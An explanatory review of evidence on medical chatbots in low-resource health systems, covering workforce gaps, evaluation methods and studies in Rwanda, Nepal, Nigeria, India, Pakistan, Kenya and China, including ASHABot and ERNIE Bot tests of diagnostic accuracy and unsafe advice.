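# Medical chatbots in low-resource health systems: evidence on deployment, safety and patient outcomes

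## What medical chatbots do in clinics short of doctors

A medical chatbot is software that gives health advice in ordinary language to a patient or health worker, either when asked or unprompted. Most of the chatbots that researchers now study in poorer countries run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text to produce written replies. Clinics in Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and elsewhere have begun to try them. These are low-resource settings, meaning health systems or clinics short of doctors, tests, medicines or money. In many such settings, the person who examines the patient is not a doctor and has no doctor to consult, and developers hope that chatbots can supply some of the missing advice.

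### Too few doctors, and uneven care

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians for every 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) give this gap as the background to their trial of an LLM tool in Kenya. Sub-Saharan Africa also has only about 1.5 nurses per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 9.2 according to the OECD's *Indicator overview* (2025).

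Newer estimates, country by country, come from the Global Burden of Disease study, an international research program that compares health across 204 countries and territories. In *Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex* (2026), its researchers estimated how many health workers there were per 10,000 people in 2023:

| | Doctors | Nurses | Community health workers |
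|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 1.7 | 9.8 | 5.5 |
| Kenya | 3.0 | 20.6 | 18.5 |
| Pakistan | 8.4 | 7.2 | 3.0 |
| Rwanda | 9.5 | 11.9 | 34.6 |
| Nepal | 10.1 | 29.1 | 16.6 |
| India | 10.5 | 10.8 | 16.2 |
| China | 31.7 | 50.5 | 5.6 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2.9 | 14.5 | 10.1 |
| High-income countries | 36.5 | 121.8 | 0.1 |

Some of these estimates are rough, and Kenya's true figure for doctors could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.6. Only China on this list, with 31.7 doctors, exceeds the 23.8 that the same researchers regard as the minimum for reasonable coverage of essential health services. But Our World in Data notes that health workers tend to concentrate in cities, so a rural clinic can have no doctor even in a country with a high national average.

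To reach that level of coverage, sub-Saharan Africa would need another 2.5 million doctors and 5.7 million nurses and midwives. Training more people will not be enough, because part of the shortage is a lack of paid posts, which chatbots cannot fix. According to the World Health Organization's *Africa's health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify* (2026), its African region has only 46% of the health workers it needs, yet an estimated 943,000 trained health workers there had no job in 2024.

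The stronger case for these tools rests on the quality of care. About 60% of deaths in low- and middle-income countries from conditions that health care can treat occur among people who had already reached the health system. Agweyu and colleagues cite this figure from Kruk and colleagues (2018) and conclude that quality is as critical a problem as access. According to WHO, health workers in its African region correctly diagnose about 62% of cases and give appropriate treatment in 40% of those, so only about one patient in four gets both the right diagnosis and the right treatment. Some of these failures must come from missing medicines, missing tests or patients who arrive too late, and better advice can do little about those. It can help where the clinician had the means to treat the patient properly but made the wrong decision.

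### Who gives the care

Clinical officers provide much of Kenya's primary care. They complete a three-year diploma in clinical medicine and then diagnose and prescribe without a doctor present, often with no senior colleague to ask. The Global Burden of Disease researchers count them separately from doctors, so the doctors' column above excludes them.

Community health workers give basic care and have less training than nurses or doctors. WHO's *Health Workforce in the Africa Region, 2013 – 2022* counted 850,000 of them among the region's 5.1 million health workers in 2022, or about one in six. Their training, pay and duties differ between countries. In Nigeria, for instance, community health extension workers hold a three-year diploma. A high number can mean that a government has invested in primary care or, as the Global Burden of Disease researchers point out, that a health system uses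 cheap labor in place of more skilled staff. These differences matter for chatbot design because advice that suits a clinical officer who can prescribe an antibiotic may be useless to a worker who can only refer the patient.

### Three kinds of tool

The simplest tools answer health workers' questions. A nurse who is unsure of a drug dose for a small child types the question into a phone and reads the reply. She has to notice that she needs help and find time to ask, so the tool does not catch mistakes she does not suspect.

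A second kind runs inside the electronic medical record, checks what the clinician enters during the visit and returns comments without being asked. AI Consult, the LLM tool that Agweyu and colleagues tested in Nairobi and neighboring Kiambu county, works this way. Such a tool can catch an error that the clinician never thought to ask about, but it cannot take account of a symptom that nobody entered. Both kinds are forms of decision support, meaning software that advises clinicians but leaves the decision to them.

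The remaining kind talks to patients, usually on their own phones. Djimeu Wouabe, Handigol and Vickers (2025), in *Lessons from the Frontier*, reviewed four pilot projects in Peru, Kenya and Nigeria and listed the main uses: giving health information, reminding people of appointments and vaccinations, following patients between visits, judging how urgent a symptom is, and supporting people in changing habits or coping with distress. In Peru, a chatbot from the EmpatIA project asked women recovering from breast cancer surgery about their pain and anxiety each day, and their doctors learned that the pain lasted longer than the doctors had assumed. Several of the women had phones and data but lacked the digital skills to use the chatbot. Patients may also act on a wrong answer without a clinician checking it first, and Djimeu Wouabe and colleagues argue that health staff must keep oversight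 of these tools.

### Scripts, rules and language models

Some medical chatbots follow a script of prewritten messages and menus. They may use language software to work out what a user is asking, but a person wrote every reply in advance. Nena, a chatbot that gives young Kenyans information about sexual and reproductive health, follows a decision tree. Its designers can check every sentence before anyone sees it, but users get no useful answer to questions outside the script.

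Older decision-support tools for clinicians follow fixed rules, such as "if the child has a fever, advise a malaria test", and can use only information entered in the expected fields. Agweyu and colleagues write that these tools have helped clinicians in poorer countries follow protocols, but that rigid logic, heavy data entry and a poor fit with clinic routines have limited their effect.

An LLM composes a new reply by repeatedly predicting the next word, so it can work from untidy free-text notes and respond to combinations of symptoms that no rule-writer foresaw. For the same reason, it can produce fluent but false statements, known as hallucinations. Agweyu and colleagues warn that because most of the training text comes from rich health systems, a model used in a poorer country may misjudge which diseases are common there or recommend a test that the clinic does not have. Developers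 can reduce the risk of such errors through retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software finds relevant passages in a set of approved documents and the model bases its answer on them. The EmpatIA team did this with material that health staff had selected.

### How researchers measure whether a tool helps

Some tests involve no real patients. Researchers may give the tool a written case or use a simulated patient, which is a person or program that follows a fixed illness script, so that they can score the advice against a known answer. Describing tests in working clinics takes more terms. For example, a clinic with ten clinicians might see 1,000 patients in a month, 500 with a new tool and 500 without it.

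A *process measure* records what clinicians did or wrote, such as how many of the 1,000 patients have a correct diagnosis in their notes. A *patient outcome* is what happened to the patient, such as whether they were still ill two weeks later. Better process measures do not guarantee better patient outcomes. Nena sent users 1,119 referrals to a Kenyan clinic, which is a process measure, but the pilot could not establish whether any user had taken one up.

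*Chart review* means judging the quality of care from the written record alone. In the imagined clinic, two doctors might read 100 sets of notes and mark each treatment plan as right or wrong. If the tool only prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, the marks may rise even if care stays the same.

In a *cluster-randomized trial*, researchers randomly assign groups instead of individual patients. Here they would randomly assign the ten clinicians, and each clinician's patients would get the same assignment. Agweyu and colleagues randomized clinical officers this way because a clinician cannot realistically use the tool with one patient and then ignore what they learned from it with the next. This design gives less precise results because patients of the same clinician tend to receive similar care, so 1,000 patients in ten clusters provide less information than 1,000 patients assigned individually.

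*Intention to treat* means analyzing patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever happened afterwards. If a clinician in the tool group ignores the tool for 100 patients, those 100 still count as tool patients. Leaving them out would bias the comparison if, for example, she ignored it mostly on her busiest days or with her sickest patients.

Suppose now that the researchers count patients who are still ill after two weeks, first for a common illness and then for a rare one:

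| | Common illness | Rare illness |
|---|---|---|
| Still ill without the tool | 50 of 500 (10%) | 10 of 500 (2%) |
| Still ill with the tool | 40 of 500 (8%) | 8 of 500 (1.6%) |
| Relative risk reduction | 20% | 20% |
| Absolute risk reduction | 2 percentage points | 0.4 percentage points |
| Number needed to treat | 50 | 250 |
| Odds ratio | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The *relative risk reduction* is the fall in risk as a share of the original risk, so a fall from 10% to 8% is a relative reduction of one fifth. The *absolute risk reduction* is the difference between the two percentages, here 2 percentage points. The *number needed to treat* is how many patients must receive care with the tool for one more to recover. It equals 1 divided by the absolute reduction, here 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50. A headline of "20% fewer failures" would be accurate for both columns, but the tool helps five times as many people in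 the first.

The *odds ratio* compares the odds of an event in two groups. The odds are the number of patients with the event divided by the number without it. For the common illness, the odds are 40 to 460 with the tool and 50 to 450 without it, so the odds ratio is 0.78. When the event is a bad one, a ratio below 1 favors the tool. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks for rare events, but it exaggerates the difference for common ones. If correct diagnoses rose from 300 of 500 records to 350 of 500, the odds ratio would be 1.56, though the number of correct diagnoses grew by only about 17%.

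Researchers often report an *adjusted* odds ratio, which allows for differences between the groups. Suppose the clinicians with the tool happened to work more nights, when sicker patients come. At night, 32 of their 200 patients stay ill (16%), against 20 of 100 for clinicians without the tool (20%). By day, the figures are 9 of 300 (3%) against 16 of 400 (4%). The tool group does better both at night and by day, but has more patients who stay ill in total, 41 of 500 against 36 of 500. Adjustment compares night with night and day with day, so it can give the opposite result from the raw totals.

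A *confidence interval* is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The usual 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repeated trials. For the common illness, treating the 1,000 patients as individually randomized, the interval around the odds ratio of 0.78 runs from 0.51 to 1.21. The data are therefore compatible with a tool that nearly halves the odds of staying ill and with one that slightly raises them. Because the interval includes 1, which means no effect, researchers would call the result not statistically significant. With 10,000 patients and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to between 0.68 and 0.90. For the rare illness, the interval with 1,000 patients is wider, from 0.31 to 2.04. A trial that counts rare events therefore needs very many patients to have a good chance of detecting a real effect, and that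 chance is called *statistical power*.

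## Answering health questions in Rwanda, Nigeria, Nepal and India

A chatbot that answers health workers' questions is the easiest kind to test, because researchers can put the same questions to models and clinicians and have doctors mark the answers, with no patient at risk. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) did this in Rwanda with questions from community health workers.

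### Questions from Rwandan community health workers

In December 2024 the team, led by the Rwandan technology company Digital Umuganda and the global health organization PATH, trained 101 workers from four districts to describe a case in a fixed order: the patient's symptoms, the background, their own assessment, what they had done, and their question for a clinician. Over three weeks the workers recorded 7,143 questions in Kinyarwanda on a phone app. Six nurses rejected 1,534 that were inaudible, badly structured or not detailed enough to answer, leaving 5,609. Malaria (1,133 questions) and maternal and newborn health (802) were the most common named topics. One worker described a 52-year-old woman, weighing 38 kilograms, who had become distressed at a commemoration of the 1994 genocide against the Tutsi. The worker had taken her to a quiet place and asked what else to do.

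Fourteen general practitioners and six senior nurses then answered 5,422 of the questions, as if they were staffing an advice line. Five LLMs answered the same questions: Gemini-2-Flash from Google, GPT-4o and o3-mini from OpenAI, the Chinese model Deepseek R1, and Meditron-70B, an open model built for medicine.

Six senior doctors scored answers to a random sample of 524 questions, working in two teams, each with two scorers and a supervisor. For each question, they scored one human answer and five LLM answers from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, omission of important information, likelihood and severity of harm, and understanding of local conditions. When two scorers differed by more than one point, they discussed the answer. The researchers dropped 18 questions on which the scorers could not agree, leaving 401 in English and 105 in Kinyarwanda.

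Gemini-2 averaged 4.49 across both languages and GPT-4o averaged 4.48. On the English questions alone, Gemini-2 scored 4.56, GPT-4o 4.53, o3-mini 4.49, Deepseek R1 4.16 and Meditron 3.99. All five scored higher than the local clinicians. Gemini-2 scored 0.83 points higher on average than the general practitioners, who therefore averaged roughly 3.7. Its lead ranged from 0.38 to 1.10 points depending on the criterion.

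The clinicians' main weakness was leaving things out. General practitioners averaged 3.38 for avoiding omissions and 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant material. The clinicians' scores also varied more across topics. Both professions did worst on family planning, where general practitioners averaged 3.42 and nurses 3.24. Gemini-2's lowest topic average, 4.32 for water and sanitation, was higher than either profession's best.

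Four of the five models answered almost as well in Kinyarwanda as in English, although Kinyarwanda has far less training text. Their scores were only 0.15 points lower on average and stayed above the clinicians' scores. The fifth model, Meditron, produced unusable text in Kinyarwanda. Linguists had already checked the transcripts against the recordings before the models received them, so the 0.15-point drop does not include the effect of speech recognition errors.

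### What the scores cannot show

The sample answers to the question about the distressed woman show one problem with the scoring. The clinician wrote a few lines, suggesting post-traumatic stress disorder and advising referral to a psychiatrist. Gemini-2's answer filled a page, with headings on breathing exercises, listening without judgment, food, confidentiality, and the worker's own need for support. Rutunda and colleagues think the scorers favored the models' answers for being structured and comprehensive. But a doctor scoring answers can reward a long one that a worker with a distressed woman has no time to read. The clinicians also earned a fixed fee per answer, so part of the gap in scores may reflect how much they chose to write rather than how much they knew.

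An average can also hide rare, serious errors, which matter more than the mean when the question is about a drug dose. If one answer in a hundred scored 1 instead of 4.5, the mean would fall by only 0.035 points, a quarter of the loss from switching to Kinyarwanda.

The questions were tidier than those a working service would receive. After a day's training in how to describe a patient, the workers made them up from typical cases, with a target of at least 60 each. The nurses then discarded about a fifth. Each exchange ended after one question and one answer, although a clinician on the phone would normally ask a follow-up question before giving advice.

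Most importantly, no worker acted on any of the answers, so the scores cannot show whether workers would have understood the advice, followed it or had the recommended medicine, or whether any patient would have recovered sooner. Rutunda and colleagues acknowledge this and write that field studies have begun. The scores also do not measure how well a model diagnoses, which other researchers have tested with written cases and simulated patients in Pakistan, Kenya and China.

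### The cost of answering and the cost of checking

The researchers paid general practitioners $5.43 per answer and nurses $3.80. An LLM answer cost an average of $0.0035 in English and $0.0044 in Kinyarwanda. Kinyarwanda costs more because companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and models split Kinyarwanda into more tokens. An exchange averaged 1,173 tokens in Kinyarwanda and 905 in English.

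On these figures, a human answer cost about 860 to 1,550 times as much as an LLM answer. Rutunda and colleagues give the cautious figure of over 500 times. The comparison somewhat overstates the LLMs' cost advantage. The clinicians' fees probably included a premium for consulting work, and the LLM price covers only text processing, not phones, mobile data, speech recognition or the staff who would run the service.

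The cost of generating answers does not include checking them. The senior doctors received $9.17 for each answer they assessed. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers, and if each asked one question every working day, checking the answers at a tenth of that fee would cost over $13 million a year, compared with about $66,000 to generate them. Rutunda and colleagues conclude that human review cannot keep up with a national service and that researchers need automatic ways to check answers.

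The obvious way to automate marking is to have one LLM mark another's answers. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, tried this in India as part of a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models. They first asked five civil society organizations working in health what people ask and what a good answer looks like. Fifteen paid native speakers then wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Many involved conflicts between family and medical advice. One person asked whether papaya leaves help against dengue, and another wanted to control diabetes without tablets.

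Three LLMs, Sarvam-M, Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, answered the questions. Twenty-three native speakers rated the answers for clarity, helpfulness, completeness and accuracy, and chose the better of each pair. Two LLMs, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, did the same. The LLM judges gave nearly every answer close to full marks, while people spread their scores much more widely and penalized missing information. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, the two LLM judges' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but at only about 0.13 with people's scores. Human and LLM judges all ranked Llama last, but people preferred Qwen3 overall and GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M.

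The weak correlation is discouraging for anyone who hopes to replace the $13 million with software, but the human raters were not doctors. They judged accuracy by whether an answer seemed trustworthy, and told the researchers they found this difficult. The correlation therefore shows that people and models disagreed, but not who was right. For the same reason, the benchmark does not measure how many answers were dangerous. A lay rater might approve of a friendly reply about diet that could lead a diabetic to stop taking necessary medicine.

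The organizations also told Hamna and colleagues that community health workers tended to prefer short answers, while patients and their carers liked longer, more reassuring ones. In Rwanda, however, answers meant for community health workers received higher scores for being fuller.

### Dangerous answers and impractical ones

In two tests, health professionals counted errors by type. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries*, Sharma, Khadka and colleagues (2026) collected questions from 9,035 people across all seven provinces of Nepal between October 2023 and February 2024. About a fifth were female community health volunteers, and the rest were members of the public. Trained staff ran sessions in which participants chatted with GPT-3.5, either on its own or with retrieval from 22 health documents. Four specialists in sexual and reproductive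 health labeled the answers to 14,132 questions.

They judged 62.1% of the answers accurate and 13.8% inaccurate, with the rest partly right. Only 35.1% were "proper", meaning accurate and also relevant, complete, current, safe, inoffensive, confidential, reasonably short and in the language of the question. Incompleteness was by far the most common fault, partly because the researchers had capped the length of replies and 65% broke off in mid-sentence.

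Language caused problems that were largely absent from the Rwandan test. People wrote 84.2% of their questions in Nepali, often in Roman letters, but only 73.5% of the replies were in Nepali. Another 7.5% mixed languages, sometimes including Hindi. When the team tested 100 of the questions on the newer GPT-4, it answered 50 accurately, compared with 26 for GPT-3.5. Of GPT-4's 21 inaccurate answers, 17 were in Nepali written in Roman letters. GPT-3.5 did far worse on this sample than on the full set, so the sample must have been unusually hard, and the 50% is a poor guide to GPT-4's general accuracy.

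The specialists marked 98 answers as unsafe, 51 as offensive and 7 as breaches of confidentiality. Their example of an unsafe answer is one that advises a victim of violence to keep silent and do nothing. An answer that recommends a contraceptive not sold in Nepal counts as culturally inappropriate. Sharma and colleagues report that 0.22% of all answers were culturally inappropriate, but the shares for the five usability faults add up to exactly 100%, so the figure is probably a share of the faults found. In that case, at most a few dozen answers were culturally inappropriate, fewer than were unsafe.

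The count of 98 unsafe answers may understate the danger. The researchers defined safety mainly in terms of violence, abuse and mental health crises, so a false statement about contraception or abortion could count as inaccurate but not unsafe. Nearly 2,000 answers were inaccurate.

In Nigeria, Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) studied whether local training data would reduce errors. They work for HelpMum, a Nigerian organization that runs WhatsApp chatbots on motherhood and vaccination. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, which means they trained it further on examples from one field. One version, MamaBot-Llama, was trained on over 36,000 questions and answers about maternal health, and clinicians had prepared about a third of them. Another, Vax-Llama, was trained on over 9,000 about vaccination. GPT-4o had generated about 89% of these from web pages, and clinicians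 had written none.

Two Nigerian doctors compared each version with the original model on 100 questions, without knowing which model had written which answer. The maternal model's average rose from 4.07 to 4.27 out of 5, a gain of 4.9%. The vaccination model's fell from 4.25 to 4.03, a loss of 5.2%. The doctors also flagged individual problems:

| Problems flagged | Maternal health, original model | Maternal health, fine-tuned | Vaccination, original model | Vaccination, fine-tuned |
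|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Safety concerns | 8 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Unsuited to the local context | 2 | 1 | 6 | 16 |
| Total | 14 | 7 | 13 | 38 |

The averages moved by about 5% in each direction, while safety concerns about vaccination rose fivefold. About two thirds of these involved the cold chain, the continuous refrigeration that keeps vaccines usable. One doctor noted that the model misjudged how long a vaccine lasts after mixing when the power fails. A nurse who followed such advice could inject a child with a spoiled vaccine and record the child as protected. Medically sound advice can also be impractical locally. The original model, for example, recommended ultrasound scans more often than a rural clinic could provide them. A pregnant woman who cannot get the scan loses little if she receives the rest of her care, but she may lose more if she stops following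 the advice altogether.

The doctors rated Vax-Llama as highly as the original model overall, even though they had flagged nearly three times as many problems in its answers. This suggests that even doctors' general impressions are a poor way to detect unsafe advice.

Ajibade and colleagues blame the quality of the vaccination data. This is plausible, but the two training sets also differed in size and subject, so the test cannot show which difference was the cause. LLMs wrote the 200 questions, and the two doctors who scored the answers work for HelpMum and co-authored the paper. The blinding reduces this conflict of interest but does not remove it.

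### ASHABot in Rajasthan

In Kenya, PROMPTS, a text-message service that uses AI to sort pregnant women's questions by urgency, already receives 15,000 questions a day, according to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026). The most detailed account of how health workers use an LLM chatbot comes from India.

India has nearly a million Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), women with three to four weeks of initial training who each look after about 1,000 people, mostly in maternal and child health. Their supervisors are nurse-midwives with 18 months of training, who cover several villages and are often hard to reach. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024) describes a WhatsApp chatbot that Microsoft Research and the Indian nonprofit Khushi Baby built for ASHAs. The chatbot runs on GPT-4, accepts text or speech in Hindi, and answers from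 a set of documents that doctors selected. If it finds nothing relevant, it replies that it does not know and passes the question to the nurse-midwives.

Before the launch, field staff asked 374 test questions. They judged 273 answers accurate and complete, 17 accurate but incomplete, and 9 inaccurate, while the other 75 replies were "I don't know". Three of the inaccurate answers came from contradictions in the government-approved documents, such as conflicting doses. Two doctors on the team separately rated the accuracy of other answers at 94% and 85%.

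From May to August 2024, 20 ASHAs and 15 nurse-midwives in the Salumbar district used the chatbot for 107 days. The ASHAs sent 1,761 messages, an average of about 88 each, but one woman sent 555 and two sent none. More than a third of the messages arrived between 5 and 9 in the morning, before or at the start of the working day. The ASHAs sent over half of the total (1,040) by tapping follow-up questions that the chatbot had suggested. They recorded another 470 by voice and typed only 251.

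Few ASHAs in another Indian project wanted to type either. The George Institute (2025), a medical research organization, added an LLM chatbot in Telugu and Hindi to a pregnancy-care system that ASHAs use in Haryana and Telangana. The first version accepted only typed questions. In the first field test, one ASHA said that ASHAs never typed on their phones, so the institute rebuilt the chatbot around speech.

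Voice messages also introduce transcription errors. ASHABot once transcribed a question about a baby's slow breathing as one about a slow mother-in-law, because the Hindi words sound alike. It identified the probable mistake and answered the intended question. It also transcribed BCG, the tuberculosis vaccine, as "BCC", and a nurse-midwife ignored the question because she assumed "BCC" was a vaccine she had never heard of. One ASHA stopped using voice messages to ask which vaccine to give because she feared that a misheard word would lead her to give the wrong one.

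The women used the chatbot partly because it did not scold them. Several had avoided asking supervisors basic questions, and some could not discuss vaginal discharge or itching with a male doctor. But some still worried about privacy. One typed a question about menstruation and deleted it because she thought the man who had introduced her to the chatbot was writing the replies. Another did not ask about domestic violence because she feared someone could trace the question to her.

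### When the chatbot had no answer

ASHABot could not answer 264 health questions, 16.4% of those it received. It was designed to send each of these to several nurse-midwives, collect at least three relevant replies, and return the majority view to the ASHA.

The nurse-midwives reached a consensus on only 19 of the 264 questions. The chatbot sent them 6,915 requests for help, and they agreed to look at a question 1,491 times. The consensus answers took about 59 hours on average to arrive, and by then the ASHAs had usually asked someone else or moved on. For urgent matters, the ASHAs turned to handbooks, the internet, nurse-midwives or doctors. One ASHA who had accidentally given an infant too much iron syrup received no answer from the chatbot and asked a more senior health officer instead.

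The nurse-midwives had reasons to ignore the requests. They were not paid for the work, some found the questions too basic, and others feared that a wrong or missing answer would stay on record. Many questions also lacked the facts needed for a safe reply. For example, one nurse-midwife did not answer a question about how long a pregnant woman can safely walk, because the answer depends on whether the pregnancy is high-risk and she had no way to ask through the system.

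Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India's frontline health workers* describes a faster service, in which the nurses' combined answer reaches the ASHA "within hours". The trial's logs do not support that description, though the service may have sped up since.

The "I don't know" replies had one benefit. ASHAs told Ramjee and colleagues that these replies made them trust the chatbot more. They first tested it with questions they could already answer, then checked it less and less. Most said that if the chatbot and their nurse-midwife disagreed, they would lean toward the chatbot, partly because its welcome message named the state health ministry as a partner. The team had warned them in training that the chatbot could be wrong.

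One ASHA's story shows how this trust can go wrong. In a crowded session she mixed up two babies, aged two and a half and three and a half months, and gave each the vaccine meant for the other. She asked ASHABot, which replied that the babies could have the missed vaccines the following month. She was relieved, and said that without that reply she would have gone back to their homes repeatedly to check on them. The advice on timing may have been right, but she seems not to have told a supervisor, and the reassurance replaced visits that could have caught a reaction. The researchers had kept the chats private from supervisors so that ASHAs would ask freely, which also meant that no supervisor would learn of such a mistake from the chatbot.

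The study measured use and opinions but followed no patients, so it does not show how often advice led to better or worse care. In polls attached to a fifth of the answers, 95.7% of responses rated the answer helpful. The interviews covered only regular users of the system (18 of the 20 ASHAs and 10 of the 15 nurse-midwives).

ASHABot has since grown well beyond the trial. Microsoft reported 869 ASHAs and more than 24,000 messages, and Khushi Baby counts 7,800 ASHAs who asked 70,000 questions in 2025, or about nine each. The women in the trial averaged ten times as many messages in three and a half months, while a field worker phoned them regularly to help and encourage them.

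## Diagnosing written cases and simulated patients in Pakistan, Kenya and China

The Rwandan test by Rutunda and colleagues scored answers to questions and did not measure whether a model can diagnose a patient. Researchers have tested diagnosis safely with invented patients. Some use vignettes, short written cases that give the doctor or model all the facts at once. Others use simulated patients, who reveal most symptoms only when asked.

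### Doctors in Pakistan with and without an LLM

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 60 licensed doctors in Pakistan between December 2024 and May 2025, which they report in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. All the doctors had already taken a course on using LLMs. The course lasted 20 hours and covered how to recognize wrong answers, according to LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi teaches. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar et al., 2025), also lists practice in writing prompts for ChatGPT.

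The researchers then gave a randomly chosen group of doctors access to GPT-4o. The other doctors could use anything except an LLM, such as PubMed or Google without its AI-written summaries, according to a copy of the trial record on the clinical trials website Syfrah (2025). Each doctor had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes.

For each vignette, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against them, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who did not know each doctor's group gave one point for each plausible diagnosis and up to two points for answers to the other parts, then converted the total to a percentage. The final diagnosis was worth less than a fifth of the marks, so a score of 70% does not mean that a doctor diagnosed 70% of the patients correctly.

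Among the 58 doctors who finished, those with GPT-4o averaged 71.4% and the others 42.6%. After adjustment, the gain was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). The team had planned a trial large enough to detect a gain of 8 points. Doctors in both groups took about ten minutes per case, so GPT-4o did not measurably save time.

Goh and colleagues had earlier run a similar trial with 50 doctors in the United States and found almost no gain. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). The Pakistani doctors may have gained more because they were trained, or because they scored only 43% unaided and had more room to improve, although the two trials may have used cases of different difficulty. Every doctor in the Pakistani trial had training, so the trial cannot distinguish between these explanations.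 LUMS concludes that training is essential, which is plausible but goes beyond what the trial tested.

GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so the doctors must have missed or rejected some good suggestions. But LUMS reports that the doctors did better than the model in 31% of cases. Qazi says these cases involved context and "red flags" (warning signs of dangerous illness) that the model seems to have missed. Some of these results may be due to chance, since scores vary from case to case. If the pattern is real, it is a strong reason to keep a doctor involved, because missing a red flag can be fatal. Qazi also warns that doctors who rely on an LLM may accept its mistakes without question.

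### Locally written cases in Kenya

The Kenyan test compared LLMs with clinicians who worked without LLM help. *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes* (Mwaniki et al., 2025) used a random sample of 507 vignettes from 5,107 written in Kenya. Kenyan clinicians and five LLMs answered them. The LLMs were GPT-4.1 and o3 from OpenAI, Gemini-2.5-Flash and MedGemma from Google, and DeepSeek-R1. Panels of doctors then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria without knowing who had written them. On all the criteria below, a higher score is better.

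| Criterion | Clinicians | Five LLMs (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Expert knowledge | 2.76 | 4.25–4.73 |
| Logical coherence | 2.96 | 4.30–4.73 |
| Little critical information left out | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Small extent of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Little irrelevant content | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |
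| No demographic bias | 4.86 | 4.91–4.94 |

The clinicians averaged below 3 on most measures of medical quality and scored worst for leaving out critical information, which was also the main weakness of the Rwandan general practitioners. The clinicians did well on relevance to the local context, one of only two criteria on which a clinician's answer had more than a 90% probability of being rated 4 or 5. Among the five LLMs, o3 had the highest average on most criteria, but their results overlapped too much to rank them reliably.

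A clinician's answer cost $3.35 and an LLM's between $0.008 and $0.017, a roughly 200- to 400-fold difference. As in Rwanda, this compares only the cost of producing the answers, and the scores may favor the LLMs because their answers were fuller. Fuller answers are less likely to explain the gap on harm, unless the doctors on the panels treated missing information as dangerous.

Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) report less encouraging results on local knowledge. In *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care*, they tested LLMs on questions built from Kenya's national guidelines and found gaps in performance on local scenarios. Questions tied to a specific document may expose errors that doctors miss when they rate a fluent answer as a whole.

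Vignettes also leave out much of the work of diagnosis. In BMJ Future Health (2026), the British general practitioner Helen Salisbury points out that invented cases usually have a right answer, while real patients often have symptoms that suggest several illnesses and others that fit none. The person who writes a vignette has already chosen the facts that matter, which someone in a clinic would have to ask for.

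### ERNIE Bot and the simulated patients

Si, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Quality safety and disparity of an AI chatbot in managing chronic diseases*, tested whether an LLM chatbot would ask a patient questions. They used ERNIE Bot 3.5, the free version of a general-purpose chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. The chatbot had over 200 million users by April 2024. The public can consult it without a doctor, although Chinese health services have not built it into their care.

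The researchers trained two simulated patients, one to portray asthma and the other unstable angina, which is chest pain from poor blood flow to the heart that can come before a heart attack. Each patient opened with a complaint such as recent chest pain or shortness of breath, gave scripted answers to ERNIE Bot's questions, and then asked for a diagnosis and medicines. The researchers compared the replies with Chinese clinical guidelines. They had chosen cases that a good doctor could diagnose from the patient's account alone, so the simulated patients took no tests.

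They also varied six facts about the patient: sex, age (55 or 65), wealth, health insurance, place of residence, and official registration as an urban or rural resident, which affects access to services in China. Each fact had two possible values, and they ran all 64 combinations three times for each illness, for a total of 384 consultations.

ERNIE Bot included a correct diagnosis in 77.3% of consultations with simulated patients and a correct medicine in 94.3%. But it recommended at least one unnecessary test in 91.9% and at least one inappropriate medicine in 57.8%. It covered only 20.3% of the essential questions and tests on the guideline checklist, and only 5.1% for asthma.

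In February 2025 the researchers sent simulated patients with the same illnesses to primary care doctors in Luohe, a city of 2.4 million people in central China, and to two newer LLMs. The doctors had agreed to take part but did not know which illnesses to expect.

| | ERNIE Bot 3.5 | Luohe doctors | ChatGPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 384 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Essential checklist items covered | 20.3% | 37.1% | 53.3% | 64.6% |
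| Correct diagnosis | 77.3% | 25.0% | 92.5% | 100% |
| Correct medicine | 94.3% | 10.0% | 100% | 100% |
| At least one unnecessary test | 91.9% | 35.0% | 92.5% | 100% |
| At least one inappropriate medicine | 57.8% | 20.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Tests per visit | 3.09 | 2.78 | 3.65 | 4.93 |
| Medicines per visit | 4.09 | 0.65 | 5.50 | 5.93 |

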